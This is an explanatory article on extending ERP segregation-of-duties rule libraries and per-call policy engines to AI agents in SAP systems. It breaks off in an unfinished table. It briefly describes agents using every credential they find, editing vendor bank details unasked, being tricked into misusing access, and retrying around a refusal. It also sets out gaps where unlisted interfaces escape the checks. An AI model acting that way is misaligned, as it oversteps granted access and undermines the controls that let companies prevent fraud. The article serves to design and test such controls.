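# Applying ERP segregation-of-duties rule libraries to the actions of AI agents

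## What a segregation-of-duties rule library contains

Segregation of duties means dividing a process so that no one party can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. In the usual example, from purchasing, the employee who adds suppliers to a company's books should not also pay them. Large companies commonly run purchasing, payments, payroll and accounts on an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system such as SAP S/4HANA, where anyone who can open the right screen can do the job. Companies therefore check people's access against a rule library, which lists the combinations of duties that no one party should have.

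AI agents can now do some of this work too. An agent here is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out by calling other systems, and it can create a purchase order without anyone opening a screen. Companies wrote their rule libraries with employees in mind, so it is unclear whether they should test an agent against the same rules when they give it access, when it requests each transaction, or in some other way. The answer depends largely on what the libraries contain, which is more mechanical than the phrase "conflicting duties" suggests.

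### Why companies divide duties

In accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' bills, a clerk who can both create vendor (supplier) records and pay vendors can commit fraud alone. The clerk invents a company, enters it as a vendor with a bank account the clerk controls, posts an invoice for work nobody did, and pays it. Each entry looks fine on its own because the vendor exists in the system, the invoice names the vendor, and the payment matches the invoice. No colleague has to look at any of it. If the clerk has only one of the two permissions, the scheme needs a second person, who may ask what the new company does. *Rulesets in SAP Access Control*, an article from SAP PRESS, a publisher of SAP manuals, uses the same fictitious vendor to explain what a conflict is.

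A rule library has to cover the power to change a vendor's record as well as the power to create one, because the first can be as dangerous as the second. From at least October 2019 to May 2021, an accounts payable processor at a defense contractor in Florida entered vendor invoices and scheduled them for payment, as the U.S. Attorney's Office reported in *Georgia Woman Pleads Guilty To More Than $1.5 Million In Fraud* (2022). She could also edit existing vendors' records, and she changed their payment details so that payments for new invoices went to accounts she had chosen. She hid this with fictitious invoices and credit memos. Her employer lost $1,757,082.73 before an audit of the accounts she handled exposed the scheme.

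In its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tells managers at federal agencies to consider separating authority over an operation, custody of the assets involved, and the accounting for it. In the clerk's case, these are accepting the vendor, releasing the money and recording the invoice. GAO acknowledges that this separation cannot absolutely prevent fraud, because employees can collude. If an agency has too few people to divide the work, its managers have to design an alternative control.

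Segregating duties does little good if it separates the wrong tasks. The U.S. Attorney's Office's March 2026 release *Jury convicts owner of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes* describes an operations manager at an Amazon warehouse in Georgia who could approve both new vendors and the payment of their invoices. She gave false vendor details to subordinates, who entered them without knowing they were false. She and another insider then approved the vendors, she approved the invoices, and Amazon paid out about $9.4 million. Having other people enter the data did not prevent the fraud, because the manager held both approval powers and had an accomplice.

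Data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, bear on how much fraud divided access prevents but don't settle the question. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. A companion ACFE summary, *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), attributes more than half of occupational frauds to missing controls or to someone overriding existing ones. It reports a median loss of $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Those medians are consistent with controls limiting what a lone fraudster can take, but they would look much the same if large thefts needed more people.

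### From business process to permission

SAP Access Control compares access with a library, which SAP calls a rule set. SAP supplies ready-made rule sets for its own systems and, it says, for some competitors' products, including Oracle's. It drew them from its own experience, its clients and what it regards as best practice. SAP's training lesson *Building a Rule Set* describes them as a template that each company should adapt. SAP PRESS recommends that companies put their additions under separate names and leave SAP's originals unchanged, so that they can compare the two after an update. Two companies with the same software may therefore have quite different libraries, and neither library has the force of law.

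The top level of a rule set consists of business processes, such as procure to pay (everything from ordering goods to paying for them) or order to cash. Each process has access risks, which are the individual entries in the library. An access risk consists of either functions (business tasks) that one party should not combine or a single action or permission that is dangerous alone. SAP's teaching example is "User can maintain vendor master data and initiate payment runs." Vendor master data is the standing record of a supplier, including its bank details. This risk combines two functions, "Maintain Vendor Master Data" and "Process Vendor Invoices".

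The description in that example mentions payment runs, but the function is about invoices, and in many companies these are separate steps. The software doesn't use the description to find conflicts. It compares a user's access with the contents of the two functions. A company that wants payment runs to count as part of the conflict has to make sure that the functions include the actions for starting one.

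A rule library contains actions and permissions. An action is something a user can start in the system. The traditional kind is a transaction code, a short code that opens one SAP program. For example, FK02 changes a vendor's master record, FB60 posts a vendor invoice, and ME21N creates a purchase order. SAP's lesson lists three other kinds. Two are on-screen applications, built with SAP's older Web Dynpro technology or its newer Fiori design. The third is an OData service, a web interface through which one program reads or changes the business records held by another.

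Agents call interfaces such as OData services, which the library's format can already include. But the analysis counts an action only if somebody has added it to the function, tied it to the right system and marked it active. If a company's "Maintain Vendor Master Data" function lists FK02 but omits the OData service that makes the same change, an agent that can make the change only through that service will not trigger the conflict.

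Permissions add detail below the level of actions. In SAP, a user who can start a transaction still needs certain values in authorization objects to do anything with it. These objects are bundles of fields that state which operations a user may perform and on which data. SAP PRESS gives the example of SU01, the transaction for managing user accounts. A rule set treats it as critical only when the user also has the authorization object S_USER_GRP with 01, 02, 05 or 06 in its activity field. Without this condition, the library would also flag the many users who can view accounts but not change them.

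SAP sorts access risks into three types. Its lesson on the cloud-based version of this analysis, *Preparing the Setup of Access Analysis Service*, gives examples of each.

- A segregation of duties risk exists when one individual can perform two or more conflicting functions and so control a process from beginning to end. Setting up a vendor and processing its payments is the standard case. Changing salary data and running the payroll is another.
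- A critical action risk needs only one function. The ability to configure a production system, the live system on which the business runs, is critical whatever other access the person has.
- A critical permission risk consists of a single authorization that is dangerous by itself. Some companies put the administration of background jobs in this category.

The difference between the types matters for agents. SAP PRESS notes that the function behind a critical permission risk cannot contain transactions. Such a risk should therefore catch the authorization whether its holder works through a screen or an unlisted interface. The other two types depend on a complete list of actions.

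Each access risk also has a level (low, medium, high or critical by default), a control objective and an owner, and SAP Access Control logs every change to the risk's definition. The owner is usually someone in the business who can explain why two tasks should be kept separate, which the security staff who enter the transaction codes often cannot do.

### How one risk becomes thousands of rules

Software can't check a user's access against a risk described in a sentence, so it first turns each access risk into rules. A rule pairs one action from each of the two conflicting functions on a given system. SAP PRESS gives a small example, a conflict between maintaining purchase orders and managing goods receipts. Each function has two transactions, so the software generates four rules, one for each possible pair. A user whose access matches any one of them has the conflict.

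The numbers grow quickly. SAP works through a risk that it numbers P086, which has three functions. One contains 21 actions, another 46 and another 34, and the risk applies to three SAP systems. The count is then

21 × 46 × 34 × 3 = 98,532 rules.

All of these rules come from a single entry in the library, and they cover only actions. The permissions and field values inside each function multiply the combinations again. SAP caps a risk at 1,679,615 rules. An older release capped it at roughly 46,656, and SAP's *Rule Generation*, the documentation for that release, uses P086 to illustrate the error message that appeared when a risk exceeded the cap.

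This arithmetic matters for agents because a company that wants its library to cover them will add OData services to existing functions. One more action in the function that has 21 would add 46 × 34 × 3 = 4,692 rules. If every action in P086 gained a matching service, each function would double and the total would rise eightfold to 788,256, still under half of the present limit. A computer can do the multiplication, but a person has to find out which of the company's many services change a vendor's bank account, and that is slower. New entries have no effect until the company generates the rules again, so SAP PRESS suggests scheduling that job to run frequently.

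A rule match does not always indicate a real problem. SAP PRESS describes a user with two roles (a role is a package of access that a company assigns as a unit). One role lets the user post vendor invoices with FB60, but only in company code 1000, which is SAP's term for one legal entity's set of books. The other lets the user change vendor records with FK02, but only in company code 2000. The rule matches, but the user cannot post invoices for vendors whose records they can change, because the two permissions apply to different company codes. SAP's organizational rules filter out such findings. Companies tend to write them for a few risks rather than the whole library, mainly because the extra analysis slows the system down.

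### When the analysis runs, and what follows a finding

SAP Access Control can run its analysis at several points in the life of a user's access, starting with role design. SAP's standard method for building a role includes an access risk analysis before the role is approved, so a role that combines vendor maintenance with invoice processing should fail before any employee receives it.

Roles that contain no conflicts can still conflict when one person holds several, so the next check comes at the access request. SAP recommends an analysis of every request for new or changed access. The person handling the request can run the analysis as a simulation, and SAP explains that the saved results are then available to the approver. An administrator might also assign a role directly, without a request. For that case, a component called the Risk Terminator runs in the background and opens a warning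 window when an assignment would create a risk. Companies can set it to report the problem or block the change.

After that, batch jobs periodically analyze existing users and roles and feed the results into dashboards, which are only as current as the last run. SAP's *Analyzing Access Risks* contrasts these dashboards with ad hoc reports, which use current data from the target systems. Internal control specialists run the analysis, and auditors can advise them on which findings are true conflicts and which are false positives. Managers or risk owners also periodically review conflicting access and either confirm that the user still needs it or ask for its removal.

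All of this concerns what a user could do. One feature of SAP Access Control tracks what users have done. It collects usage data and raises an alert after somebody executes conflicting or critical access. In GAO's terms, the alert is a detective control, which discovers an unwanted result so that someone can correct it. Refusing the access is a preventive control, and GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first.

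When an analysis finds a conflict, the first step in SAP's approach is to remove the access if possible. SAP's *Remediating Access Risks* advises companies to start with roles and turn to individual users last. If one role contains three segregation-of-duties risks and 3,000 users have that role, the reports will show 9,000 violations, and repairing the role clears them all. The repairs are often routine, such as deleting unused transactions or removing the power to change data from a role meant only for display. The administrator can simulate a change first to see whether it would remove the conflict or create another. Violations would multiply in the same way if a company gave one badly designed role to several hundred agents.

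Sometimes the conflict has to stay, for example because an office has only two people. The company then assigns a mitigating control, a documented check that limits the harm, such as a monthly review of changed vendor records. For short-lived needs, the company can grant temporary emergency access, which requires a stated reason and leaves a log for someone to review.

### Agents, tool calls and two kinds of check

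An agent uses an ERP system by making tool calls. Each call is a request to another system that names an operation and its arguments, such as posting an invoice for vendor 20417 with an amount of $8,200. AWS offers a server for SAP that lets agents discover a company's OData services and create, read, update and delete business objects such as purchase orders and finance documents. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and software.

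SAP's *Model Context Protocol Adapter*, which is still in beta, lets developers offer services built with SAP's programming framework to agents over MCP, alongside OData. SAP's lesson on rule sets does not list MCP tools among its kinds of action. A call that enters the system through an OData service can still match an entry in the library, but a tool that reaches the business logic another way may have no matching entry. The trade publication Techzine reported in 2026 that SAP's terms bar outside agents from calling its interfaces directly and that SAP sells a gateway for them with a charge per call.

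Because every tool call arrives as a structured request, other software can examine it before it takes effect. A policy engine is software outside the agent that allows, refuses or holds tool calls according to written rules. A held call typically waits for a person to approve it. A language model that has misread its instructions or been tricked cannot override these rules, because a separate program applies them. SAP advises developers to log each tool call with the caller's identity, the parameters, the SAP interface it targets and the status of the response. A policy engine would need most of the same facts before the call goes through.

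A rule library supports two kinds of check. An assignment-time check tests the access a party holds, or is about to receive, against the library. Nearly everything SAP Access Control does is assignment-time checking, including its batch jobs, which also examine what a user's access would permit. A transaction-time check tests one requested action against a rule when it is requested.

Assignment-time and transaction-time checks can give different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent can update vendor records and post vendor invoices for a company with 40,000 vendors. The assignment-time check reports a conflict on the first day, whether or not the agent ever does both for the same vendor. A transaction-time check could let it update vendor 20417 and post invoices for all the others, and stop it only when it tries to post one for 20417. To do that, the policy engine needs two things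 that a rule library does not contain: a record of who did what earlier, and a shared object, here the vendor number, that links the earlier step to the one now requested. The engine also has to decide before every call.

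## The view that agents should be checked as users are

The simplest approach treats an agent as one more user account, with no check at transaction time. The company gives the agent its own user in SAP, assigns it roles, and runs the same access risk analysis that it runs for a clerk. If the agent's access contains a conflict, someone deals with it before the agent starts work.

### The case for using the existing library

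A company that runs SAP Access Control already has a rule library, an owner for each access risk, a procedure for access requests and a schedule of reviews. Adding an agent requires one more analysis. The company doesn't have to install a policy engine that checks every tool call before it runs, or keep a record of who acted on which vendor. Its auditors have read reports from such analyses for years, though they may want more evidence about an agent than about a clerk.

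Assignment-time checks may also suit agents better than people. For people, these checks tend to overstate the danger, because many employees never use much of their access and don't know they have it. Agents are more likely to use theirs. In slides for a 2026 customer session, identity specialists at SAP warned that agents "use every credential and authorization they find to perform the task". If a payment to a supplier fails because the bank details are out of date, a clerk would probably ask the colleague who maintains vendor records. An agent that can edit those records might correct the details itself, without any bad intent and without anyone else looking at the change. The specialists also warned that people can trick agents into misusing their access. Withholding a permission prevents an agent from misusing it even if someone tricks the agent.

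### SAP's principles for its own agents

Joule is SAP's AI assistant, and Joule Agents are the agents that work inside SAP's business software. *SAP TechEd in 2026* (MacDonald and Taylor, 2026) reports that SAP now offers 40 assistants and 300 agents, including those from its partners. The *Joule Agents Compliance Brief* (SAP, 2026) sets out three principles for governing Joule Agents that together come close to treating an agent as a user.

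SAP's first principle is that every agent has its own identity. SAP logs the agent's actions under that identity rather than a shared system account, in the same place it logs what people do. The log also records the agent's exact permissions at the time of each action, the person it acted for, and any actions SAP blocked. The permissions record is useful to a reviewer because the agent's permissions on the day of a suspicious invoice may differ from its permissions today.

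The next principle limits an agent that acts for a person to a subset of that person's permissions. A conflict requires two permissions, so if the person does not hold both, the agent cannot hold both either. If a company has already removed the conflicts from its employees' access, its agents will therefore have no conflicts, as long as each agent works for only one person.

That guarantee is limited. If a company tolerates an accounts manager's conflict because of a mitigating control, the manager's agent may hold the same conflict, since a subset of the manager's permissions can include all of them. An agent might also update a vendor for one employee and then post that vendor's invoice for another. Neither employee has a conflict, but the agent has done both steps. Whether that counts as a violation depends on whether the company treats the agent or the employees as the acting party.

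SAP's third principle is that agents work within existing controls. They need the same role-based authorizations as people, and their transactions go through the same approval workflows. If a company requires a manager to approve invoices above $10,000, an agent's $12,000 invoice also needs a manager's approval.

The subset rule covers only agents that act for somebody. SAP's identity slides also describe agents that act on their own, with their own roles and policies. No employee's access limits these agents, so the company has to find any conflicts by analyzing the agent's account. The brief does not mention segregation of duties or rule sets. SAP writes only that agents are subject to the "compliance and audit controls" that govern people, so a company has to check for itself that these include access risk analysis. SAP wrote the brief about its own product, and it contains no test results.

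### The identity store and the Agent Gateway

A company can analyze an agent as an account only if the agent has one. SAP keeps agents' accounts in SAP Cloud Identity Services, which it already uses for people. SAP's *Agent Identity*, an article for system architects, explains that the service's directory stores human and agent identities together and gives each a global user ID. Another part of the service copies the identities and their role assignments to the connected applications.

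The Agent Gateway carries the traffic. Agents from other companies reach SAP's agents through it, using Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for exchanging requests between agents. SAP's own agents also communicate through it. SAP describes three checks, which for a request to post an invoice would work as follows:

1. The gateway checks whether the person or agent making the request may use the accounts-payable agent at all.
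2. When the accounts-payable agent calls a tool, the gateway checks whether it may use that function. If the agent is acting for a person, the gateway limits the call to access that both of them have.
3. The SAP application applies its own authorizations, including details such as the company code.

Each of these steps tests a single call against the agent's existing access, and none compares one function with another. If an agent can both maintain vendors and post invoices, a vendor change passes all three checks and so does the invoice that follows. The gateway can keep an agent within its assigned access, but only the rule library can show that this access contains a conflict.

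The gateway also makes it harder to decide which account to analyze. In SAP's example, a procurement agent on another company's platform requests the status of a purchase order. It proves its identity to the gateway, which forwards the request to SAP's procurement agent. The outside agent never receives credentials for the ERP system. An analysis of its account would probably find no SAP permissions, because SAP's agent retrieves the status. The company running the ERP system would have to analyze SAP's agent and keep track of who can send it requests.

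### Whether the check on tool calls has shipped

The second check matters most for conflicts, but its status is unclear. In *Agent Identity*, SAP wrote that it would release the enforcement point between an agent and its interfaces and tools in the second half of 2026. When SAP (2026) showed the three checks to its user groups on July 16, it marked the second with an asterisk and said in a footnote that the material "contains roadmap items".

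SAP's announcements from late October do not show that it has released the check. ITWeb's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* quotes SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, as saying that the platform is "now generally available with all its capabilities". That might include the check, but he was speaking of the platform in general. In a press release of October 27, *SAP Empowers AI Developers* (2026), SAP announced enforced access control for outside agents that call Joule Agents. This controls who may use an agent, which is the first check. The release also describes, in the future tense, an Enterprise AI Gateway with central policy enforcement.

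Two other SAP products do something similar. SAP advertises that its AI Agent Hub lets production workflows call only verified MCP servers. This limits which servers an agent can reach, but not necessarily what it does there. The German trade article *Sechs Fragen an SAP vor dem Einsatz von OpenShell* (2026) covers Joule Studio, SAP's tool for building and running agents. According to SAP, Joule Studio's runtime applies permissions, role-based policies and process context before it passes an action on. Neither description is detailed enough to show that an agent's scope limits every call to an SAP interface.

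Suppose a company restricts an agent to posting invoices, and the accounts manager who holds a tolerated conflict asks it to change a vendor's bank details. With the second check in place, the gateway blocks the request because the agent's scope does not include vendor records. Without it, the SAP application may check only the manager's authorizations, which allow the change. A company can test this on its own system by making the same request for a dummy vendor. If the change goes through, the system is not enforcing the agent's narrower scope.

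### What access-governance vendors add

Several companies sell software that extends conflict rules to agents. One of them, SafePaaS, recommends in *Governing AI Access in SAP Landscapes* that companies give each agent a separate account with a named owner and create roles for agents that people cannot be assigned. The rule set should then explicitly cover those roles and accounts, using the usual conflicting pairs, such as creating a vendor and releasing a payment.

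The gap SafePaaS describes is plausible, though the company has an interest in finding gaps. It writes that agents built outside SAP's own applications often run under shared technical accounts, which companies set up to exchange data between systems. One such account might read financial documents in S/4HANA, update supplier records in Ariba (SAP's purchasing software) and access personnel data in a third system. A segregation-of-duties analysis can flag the account, but the result doesn't show which of the programs using it are agents or which permissions each program needs.

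Its worked example is a hypothetical assistant for warehouse staff. The assistant compares deliveries with purchase orders and proposes goods receipts, the records that confirm a delivery has arrived, but it cannot post them. The company gives it a dedicated account with one role, runs the conflict analysis before connecting it, and sends the request to the logistics owner and to risk staff or internal auditors for approval. Letting the assistant post low-value receipts later would require a new request and a new analysis. When the project ends, the company locks the account and revokes its keys but keeps the logs.

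All of this is standard practice for employees who join, change jobs and leave, but SafePaaS gives no figures on how well it works for agents. SAP says its identity services gained an option in the second quarter of 2026 to block and delete inactive accounts automatically, which partly supports the last step.

### An accounts-payable agent under analysis

For example, a company may want to use an agent with its own SAP account to handle vendor invoices. The agent's role lets it call two OData services, one that changes vendor records and one that posts invoices. The rule library contains SAP's standard access risk that combines the functions "Maintain Vendor Master Data" and "Process Vendor Invoices".

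If the company has kept its library up to date and each function lists one transaction code and one service, the software generates four rules, and the agent matches one.

| Action in "Maintain Vendor Master Data" | Action in "Process Vendor Invoices" | Does the agent have both? |
|---|---|---|
| FK02 | FB60 | No |
| FK02 | Invoice service | No |
| Vendor service | FB60 | No |
| Vendor service | Invoice service | Yes |

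One match is enough for the software to go on to check the permissions. The agent can change vendor records and post invoices, both in company code 1000, so filtering by company code would not remove the finding. The software reports a segregation-of-duties conflict on the agent's account, and the risk owner has to decide what to do about it.

The owner could split the agent into two accounts, one with the vendor service and the other with the invoice service. A second analysis would then find no conflict in either account, even if both ran the same model with the same instructions. Critics of this approach doubt that two such agents can check each other.

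The owner could instead remove the agent's access to the vendor service. The agent would still post invoices, but when it found outdated bank details, it would draft a change for an employee to enter. The added work would depend on how often vendors change banks. If 2 percent of 40,000 vendors did so in a year, employees would enter 800 changes, or about three per working day.

The last option is to leave the access unchanged and assign a mitigating control. Each month a reviewer would compare the vendors whose records the agent changed with the invoices it posted for them. The report would still list the conflict, with the control next to it. But an agent can post invoices at any hour, and they may already have been paid by the time of the review.

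In this case I expect cutting the access to be the best choice, because it removes the dangerous combination and adds only a few minutes of work a day. It would be a worse choice if the agent were mainly meant to clean up vendor records.

### What the analysis misses

The analysis covers what an agent could do, not what it did, so a clean result shows only that the agent lacks certain combinations of access. An agent that can only post invoices can still post the same invoice twice or accept a forged one, and the analysis would miss both errors because neither requires a conflicting combination of access.

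Conflicts can also arise across systems. SAPinsider, in an article promoting the access-governance vendor Saviynt, argues that when agents chain actions across SAP modules and other systems, the conflicts show up in the workflow and not in "static entitlement lists". For example, if an agent changes a supplier's bank details in Ariba under one account and posts the invoice in S/4HANA under another, a library that covers each system separately won't flag the conflict. Rules that span both systems can catch it if somebody has linked the two accounts to the same agent.

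#### Interfaces and agents that nobody has listed

If the company in the example had never added the two OData services to its functions, the analysis would find no conflict, and its report would look the same as one for a harmless agent.

Companies can also look for such gaps by listing every service that an agent's account may call and checking which ones appear in no function. Most of these will be harmless, such as services that only display data, but somebody has to examine each one that changes a record.

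The number of possible routes makes this harder. According to ASUG, an association of SAP customers, SAP is steering agents toward a few approved routes, including A2A and an MCP gateway. Customers may also use MCP servers from other suppliers, but SAP makes customers responsible for the security and compliance of those servers. Customers will probably also have to work out which tools on such a server can change a vendor record.

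A company also can't analyze an agent it doesn't know exists. SAP's *AI Agent Sprawl* (2026) cites a survey by SAP LeanIX where fewer than half of organizations could see an inventory of their agents. LeanIX sells tools for making these inventories, so it gains from the finding. SAP also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune Global 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028. Reviewing that many once a year would mean about 600 reviews every working day. Most will probably never touch an ERP system, but even a small fraction would strain a review cycle that managers already fit around other work.

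#### Rules that fail without a warning

The library can list every action correctly and still miss a conflict. SAP's *Access Risk Analysis returns no results for a specific risk*, a support note for SAP Access Control 12.0, describes a system that analyzed other risks correctly but reported no violations of one risk, although users had the conflicting access. The note's keywords include "permission logic" and the use of "or" and "and" between authorization values, which suggests that the problem was in the function's definition.

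A small mistake of this kind can hide a conflict. Suppose a function should match anyone who can create vendor records (activity 01) or change them (activity 02), but the person who set it up joined the two with "and". An employee with a broad role has both activities, so the analysis still flags them. An agent with a narrow role has only activity 02. It can redirect a vendor's payments but doesn't meet the condition, so the analysis doesn't flag it. Although giving agents as little access as possible is good practice, it makes this error harder to notice, because the rule appears to work for everyone else.

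The total number of violations won't reveal a broken rule, because the other risks keep producing results. A more reliable test is to create dummy accounts with known conflicts, including some with only the narrow access an agent would get, and run the analysis on them after every change to the library. If the analysis finds no conflict in one of these accounts, the rule for that conflict is broken.

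## The view that conflicts should be checked at each transaction

When an access risk analysis finds the vendor conflict on the invoice agent's account, the risk owner can also leave both permissions in place and put a policy engine between the agent and SAP. The agent can then change vendor records and post invoices, and the engine refuses a call only when the agent tries to do both for the same vendor.

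### Why an agent might need conflicting access

Supporters of this approach argue that an agent with narrow access can't do the work companies want from it. ERP software already handles most routine cases, which leaves exceptions such as an invoice that SAP has blocked. Clearing a blocked invoice may mean checking the purchase order, the vendor's history, the goods receipt and the approval limits, according to ERP Today's *AWS Is Giving SAP Agents a Rulebook for ERP Exceptions*. Nobody knows in advance which record will need fixing. Outdated bank details require a change to the vendor's record, while a wrong price requires a change to the purchase order. A role wide enough for all of these cases will probably contain a conflict.

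SAPinsider makes a similar argument in an article about NextLabs, which sells software that evaluates each request as it arrives. The article calls an agent that carries a process from start to finish over-privileged by design, because it holds more access than any one task needs. The article includes no measurements, and NextLabs has a commercial interest in the argument. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that systems should authorize each tool call separately instead of trusting an agent broadly at the start. This applies complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system checks every attempted access at the point of use.

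Much of the broad access that agents need is read-only, though. All the checks on the blocked invoice read records without changing them, and a well-built rule library excludes display-only access. The argument justifies conflicting access only when the agent must make changes on both sides of a conflict. Even then, the agent could make one change and draft the other for an employee.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* defends transaction-time checks by comparing them with the alternatives. It argues that a hard-coded workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model, and that people who have to approve too many steps get tired and stop looking closely.

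### Where the idea comes from

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson described a security policy for commercial computing in which a different person performs each step of a process. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, point out that an administrator had to maintain this separation by hand when granting access. The work was difficult and administrators rarely repeated it, so this assignment-time check produced a fixed list of who could do what.

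*Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) attaches the rule to the record instead. Each record has an expression that limits which steps people can take on it and in what pattern. As people carry out the steps, the expression becomes a history of who did what. An invoice might start with the expression "a clerk enters, a supervisor approves, a clerk pays", with a different person required for each step. Once Ana has entered the invoice, the first item becomes "Ana entered", and the system won't let her pay it. She can still pay invoices that other clerks entered. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) compares the mechanism to the controls in paper-based offices, where people might sign a voucher as it moves from desk to desk.

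Nash and Poland examined a security product that businesses used for financial transactions. They found that it enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties, but did not satisfy the Clark and Wilson rules. According to Simon and Zurko, Nash and Poland proposed that a different user should carry out each transaction on a given record, and suggested using Sandhu's expressions to keep the transaction history.

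By 1997 there were several versions of segregation of duties, and Simon and Zurko classified them. The last column of the table below applies each version to an invoice agent that requests both the vendor role and the invoice role.

| Version | What it forbids | Effect on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Static | One party having both roles | It cannot have both roles |
| Simple dynamic | Using both roles at the same time | It can change a vendor, switch roles and post that vendor's invoice |
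| Object-based | Acting on a record again after acting on it once | It cannot invoice a vendor it changed, or correct its own typing error in the record |
| Operational | Roles that together cover a whole business task | It cannot have both roles if these two steps make up the task |
| History-based | Performing all the steps of a task on the same record | It can do both steps, but not for the same vendor |

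Simple dynamic separation would do almost nothing here, since software can switch roles instantly. Supporters of transaction-time checks want agents to be subject to history-based separation, which Simon and Zurko added themselves. It requires a record of past actions, which they picture as a three-dimensional table of parties, actions and targets. With 300 agents, two functions and 40,000 vendors, the table has 24 million yes-or-no entries and takes up only about three megabytes.

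Simon and Zurko reject static separation as too rigid because people often have good reasons to act in both roles. This argument is weaker for agents because a company can create a second agent account at almost no cost and give each account one role, whereas an office with two employees may not be able to afford a third. Checking conflicts at each transaction is therefore most valuable if two agents built on the same model do not count as two parties.

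### The two rules stated formally

Let F1 be the set of actions in "Maintain Vendor Master Data" and F2 the set in "Process Vendor Invoices". Let A(p) be the set of actions that party p has or ever had access to. The history H lists every completed step as a party, an action and a shared object, here the vendor.

The assignment rule is a condition on access:

For every party p, A(p) contains no action from F1, or it contains no action from F2.

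The transaction rule is a condition on a single request:

Refuse party p's request to perform an F2 action on object o if H shows that p earlier performed an F1 action on o.

A company that satisfies the assignment rule also satisfies the transaction rule. If a party p violated the transaction rule by completing an F1 action on vendor 20417 and later an F2 action on the same vendor, A(p) would have to contain actions from both sets, because a party can complete an action only while it has access to that action. The assignment rule forbids A(p) from containing both.

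An agent can break the assignment rule without breaking the transaction rule. For example, an agent with both services might change vendor 20417 and then post invoices only for other vendors. It breaks the assignment rule from its first day but never breaks the transaction rule. The transaction rule is therefore less strict, which is why its supporters prefer it.

The proof depends on A(p) including past access. Suppose an employee maintains vendor records until March, loses that access, and moves to invoice processing in April. An analysis of current access finds no conflict in either month. But if the employee changed vendor 20417 in March and posts its invoice in April, the transaction rule blocks the invoice. Simon and Zurko avoid the problem by defining static separation so that no one person is *ever* allowed to perform both roles, which is stricter than checking only current access.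 Transaction-time checks can therefore catch some sequences that a company's existing analysis misses, particularly when an administrator changes an agent's roles often.

The transaction rule also covers only one order of events. An agent could post an invoice for vendor 20417 and then change its bank details before the payment run, and the money would still go to the wrong account. An access risk in the library doesn't specify an order, so a faithful translation needs a mirror rule that refuses an F1 action on o if p earlier performed an F2 action on o. By the same proof, a company that satisfies the assignment rule also satisfies the mirror rule. Simon and Zurko allow a policy to contain both order-dependent steps, such as approving a purchase only after someone has created it, and order-independent ones, such as two approvals in either order.

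Some risks, such as SAP's P086, combine three functions. For these, the engine would let a party perform actions from any two of the functions on the same object but block any action from the third.

### Translating the vendor conflict in seven steps

A company can turn the vendor conflict in its rule library into a transaction rule as follows.

1. Regroup the generated rules into functions. The engine has no use for thousands of pairs. P086 produces 98,532 rules, but they come from 21 + 46 + 34 = 101 actions on three systems, so a policy engine needs at most 303 entries. In the invoice agent's case, the four rules shrink to two functions with two actions each. If somebody has switched off particular pairs, the company should find out why first, because regrouping will bring them back.

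2. Map each action to a tool call. The agent can't use the transaction codes FK02 and FB60, so the two OData services are what matter. In the policy below, they become `change_vendor` and `post_invoice`. With AWS's server for SAP, which gives agents general tools for finding and using services, the mapping may have to consider the service and the operation as well as the name of the tool. AWS lets companies connect the server to SAP's live catalog of services or supply a list of their own. With the live catalog, an agent can discover a new service as soon as someone activates it. A policy engine that refuses every call no rule covers will keep that service closed until somebody maps it. The same omission in a rule library would hide the conflict.

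3. Turn permission fields into conditions on the call's arguments. If the agent's role covers only company code 1000, the policy allows only calls with that company code. The activity values 01 and 02, for creating and changing a vendor, become the create and update operations of the vendor service. Company code needs some care. If a vendor has a single bank account on file for all of the company's legal entities, a change made under code 2000 also redirects payments under code 1000, so the engine should ignore the company code when it compares the two steps.

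4. Name the shared object. The rule library does not record it, so someone who knows the process has to add it. The vendor number works here because both calls contain it. It is not a perfect choice, because one supplier may have two vendor numbers, and one vendor's record may name another vendor as the payee. In other conflicts the calls share no such field, and some of them resist translation altogether.

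5. Set a look-back period. The engine has to know how long a vendor change should count against the agent. A period of 90 days would cover several monthly invoices. The risk doesn't end on day 91, however, since a false bank account stays in the record until somebody corrects it. It would be safer to let the restriction end only after another party has confirmed the change.

6. Choose whether to refuse, hold or log. Refusing stops the call, and holding it passes the decision to a person. Logging lets the call through and leaves a record, which makes it useful for a trial period but no substitute for a preventive control. How holds and overrides should work is a question of its own. The message that the agent receives after a refusal matters too. Progent, a research system described below, tells the agent by default to try other tools or arguments. After a refused invoice, that might prompt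 the agent to look for another vendor number. A better message would tell it to pass the invoice to an employee.

7. Replay past postings. The company exports a year of vendor changes and invoices, runs them through the policy in date order and counts the refusals. If it keeps the employees' names in the data, it will probably find very few, because the existing library already keeps the two duties apart. It should replace all the names with the agent's, since one agent would now be doing everyone's work. It should also add a few false sequences to make sure the policy catches them.

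Before the policy goes live, the company has to load recent vendor changes and invoices into the history. Otherwise the engine starts with no record of what existing agents have done.

### Six calls through the policy

The finished policy treats the agent's own identity as the acting party, although a company could also count the employee the agent works for.

```
party:      the agent account that makes the call
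F1:         change_vendor  (create or update)
F2:         post_invoice   (create)
object:     vendor number
look-back:  90 days
allow:      F1 and F2 calls in company code 1000

for each call:
    if no allow rule covers it:
        refuse
    if it is an F2 call, and this party made an F1 call
    on the same vendor within the look-back period:
        refuse
    if it is an F1 call, and this party made an F2 call
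    on the same vendor within the look-back period:
        refuse
    otherwise:
        add the step to the history and send the call to SAP
        if SAP rejects the call, remove the step again
```

The engine records each call in the history before sending it to SAP. If it waited for SAP's confirmation, an agent could make two conflicting calls at almost the same moment and have both allowed, because neither would be in the history when the engine checked the other. For the same reason, the engine has to check and record one call before it starts checking another for the same vendor.

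Suppose an agent called AP-01 makes six calls. All except the fifth are in company code 1000.

| Date | Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
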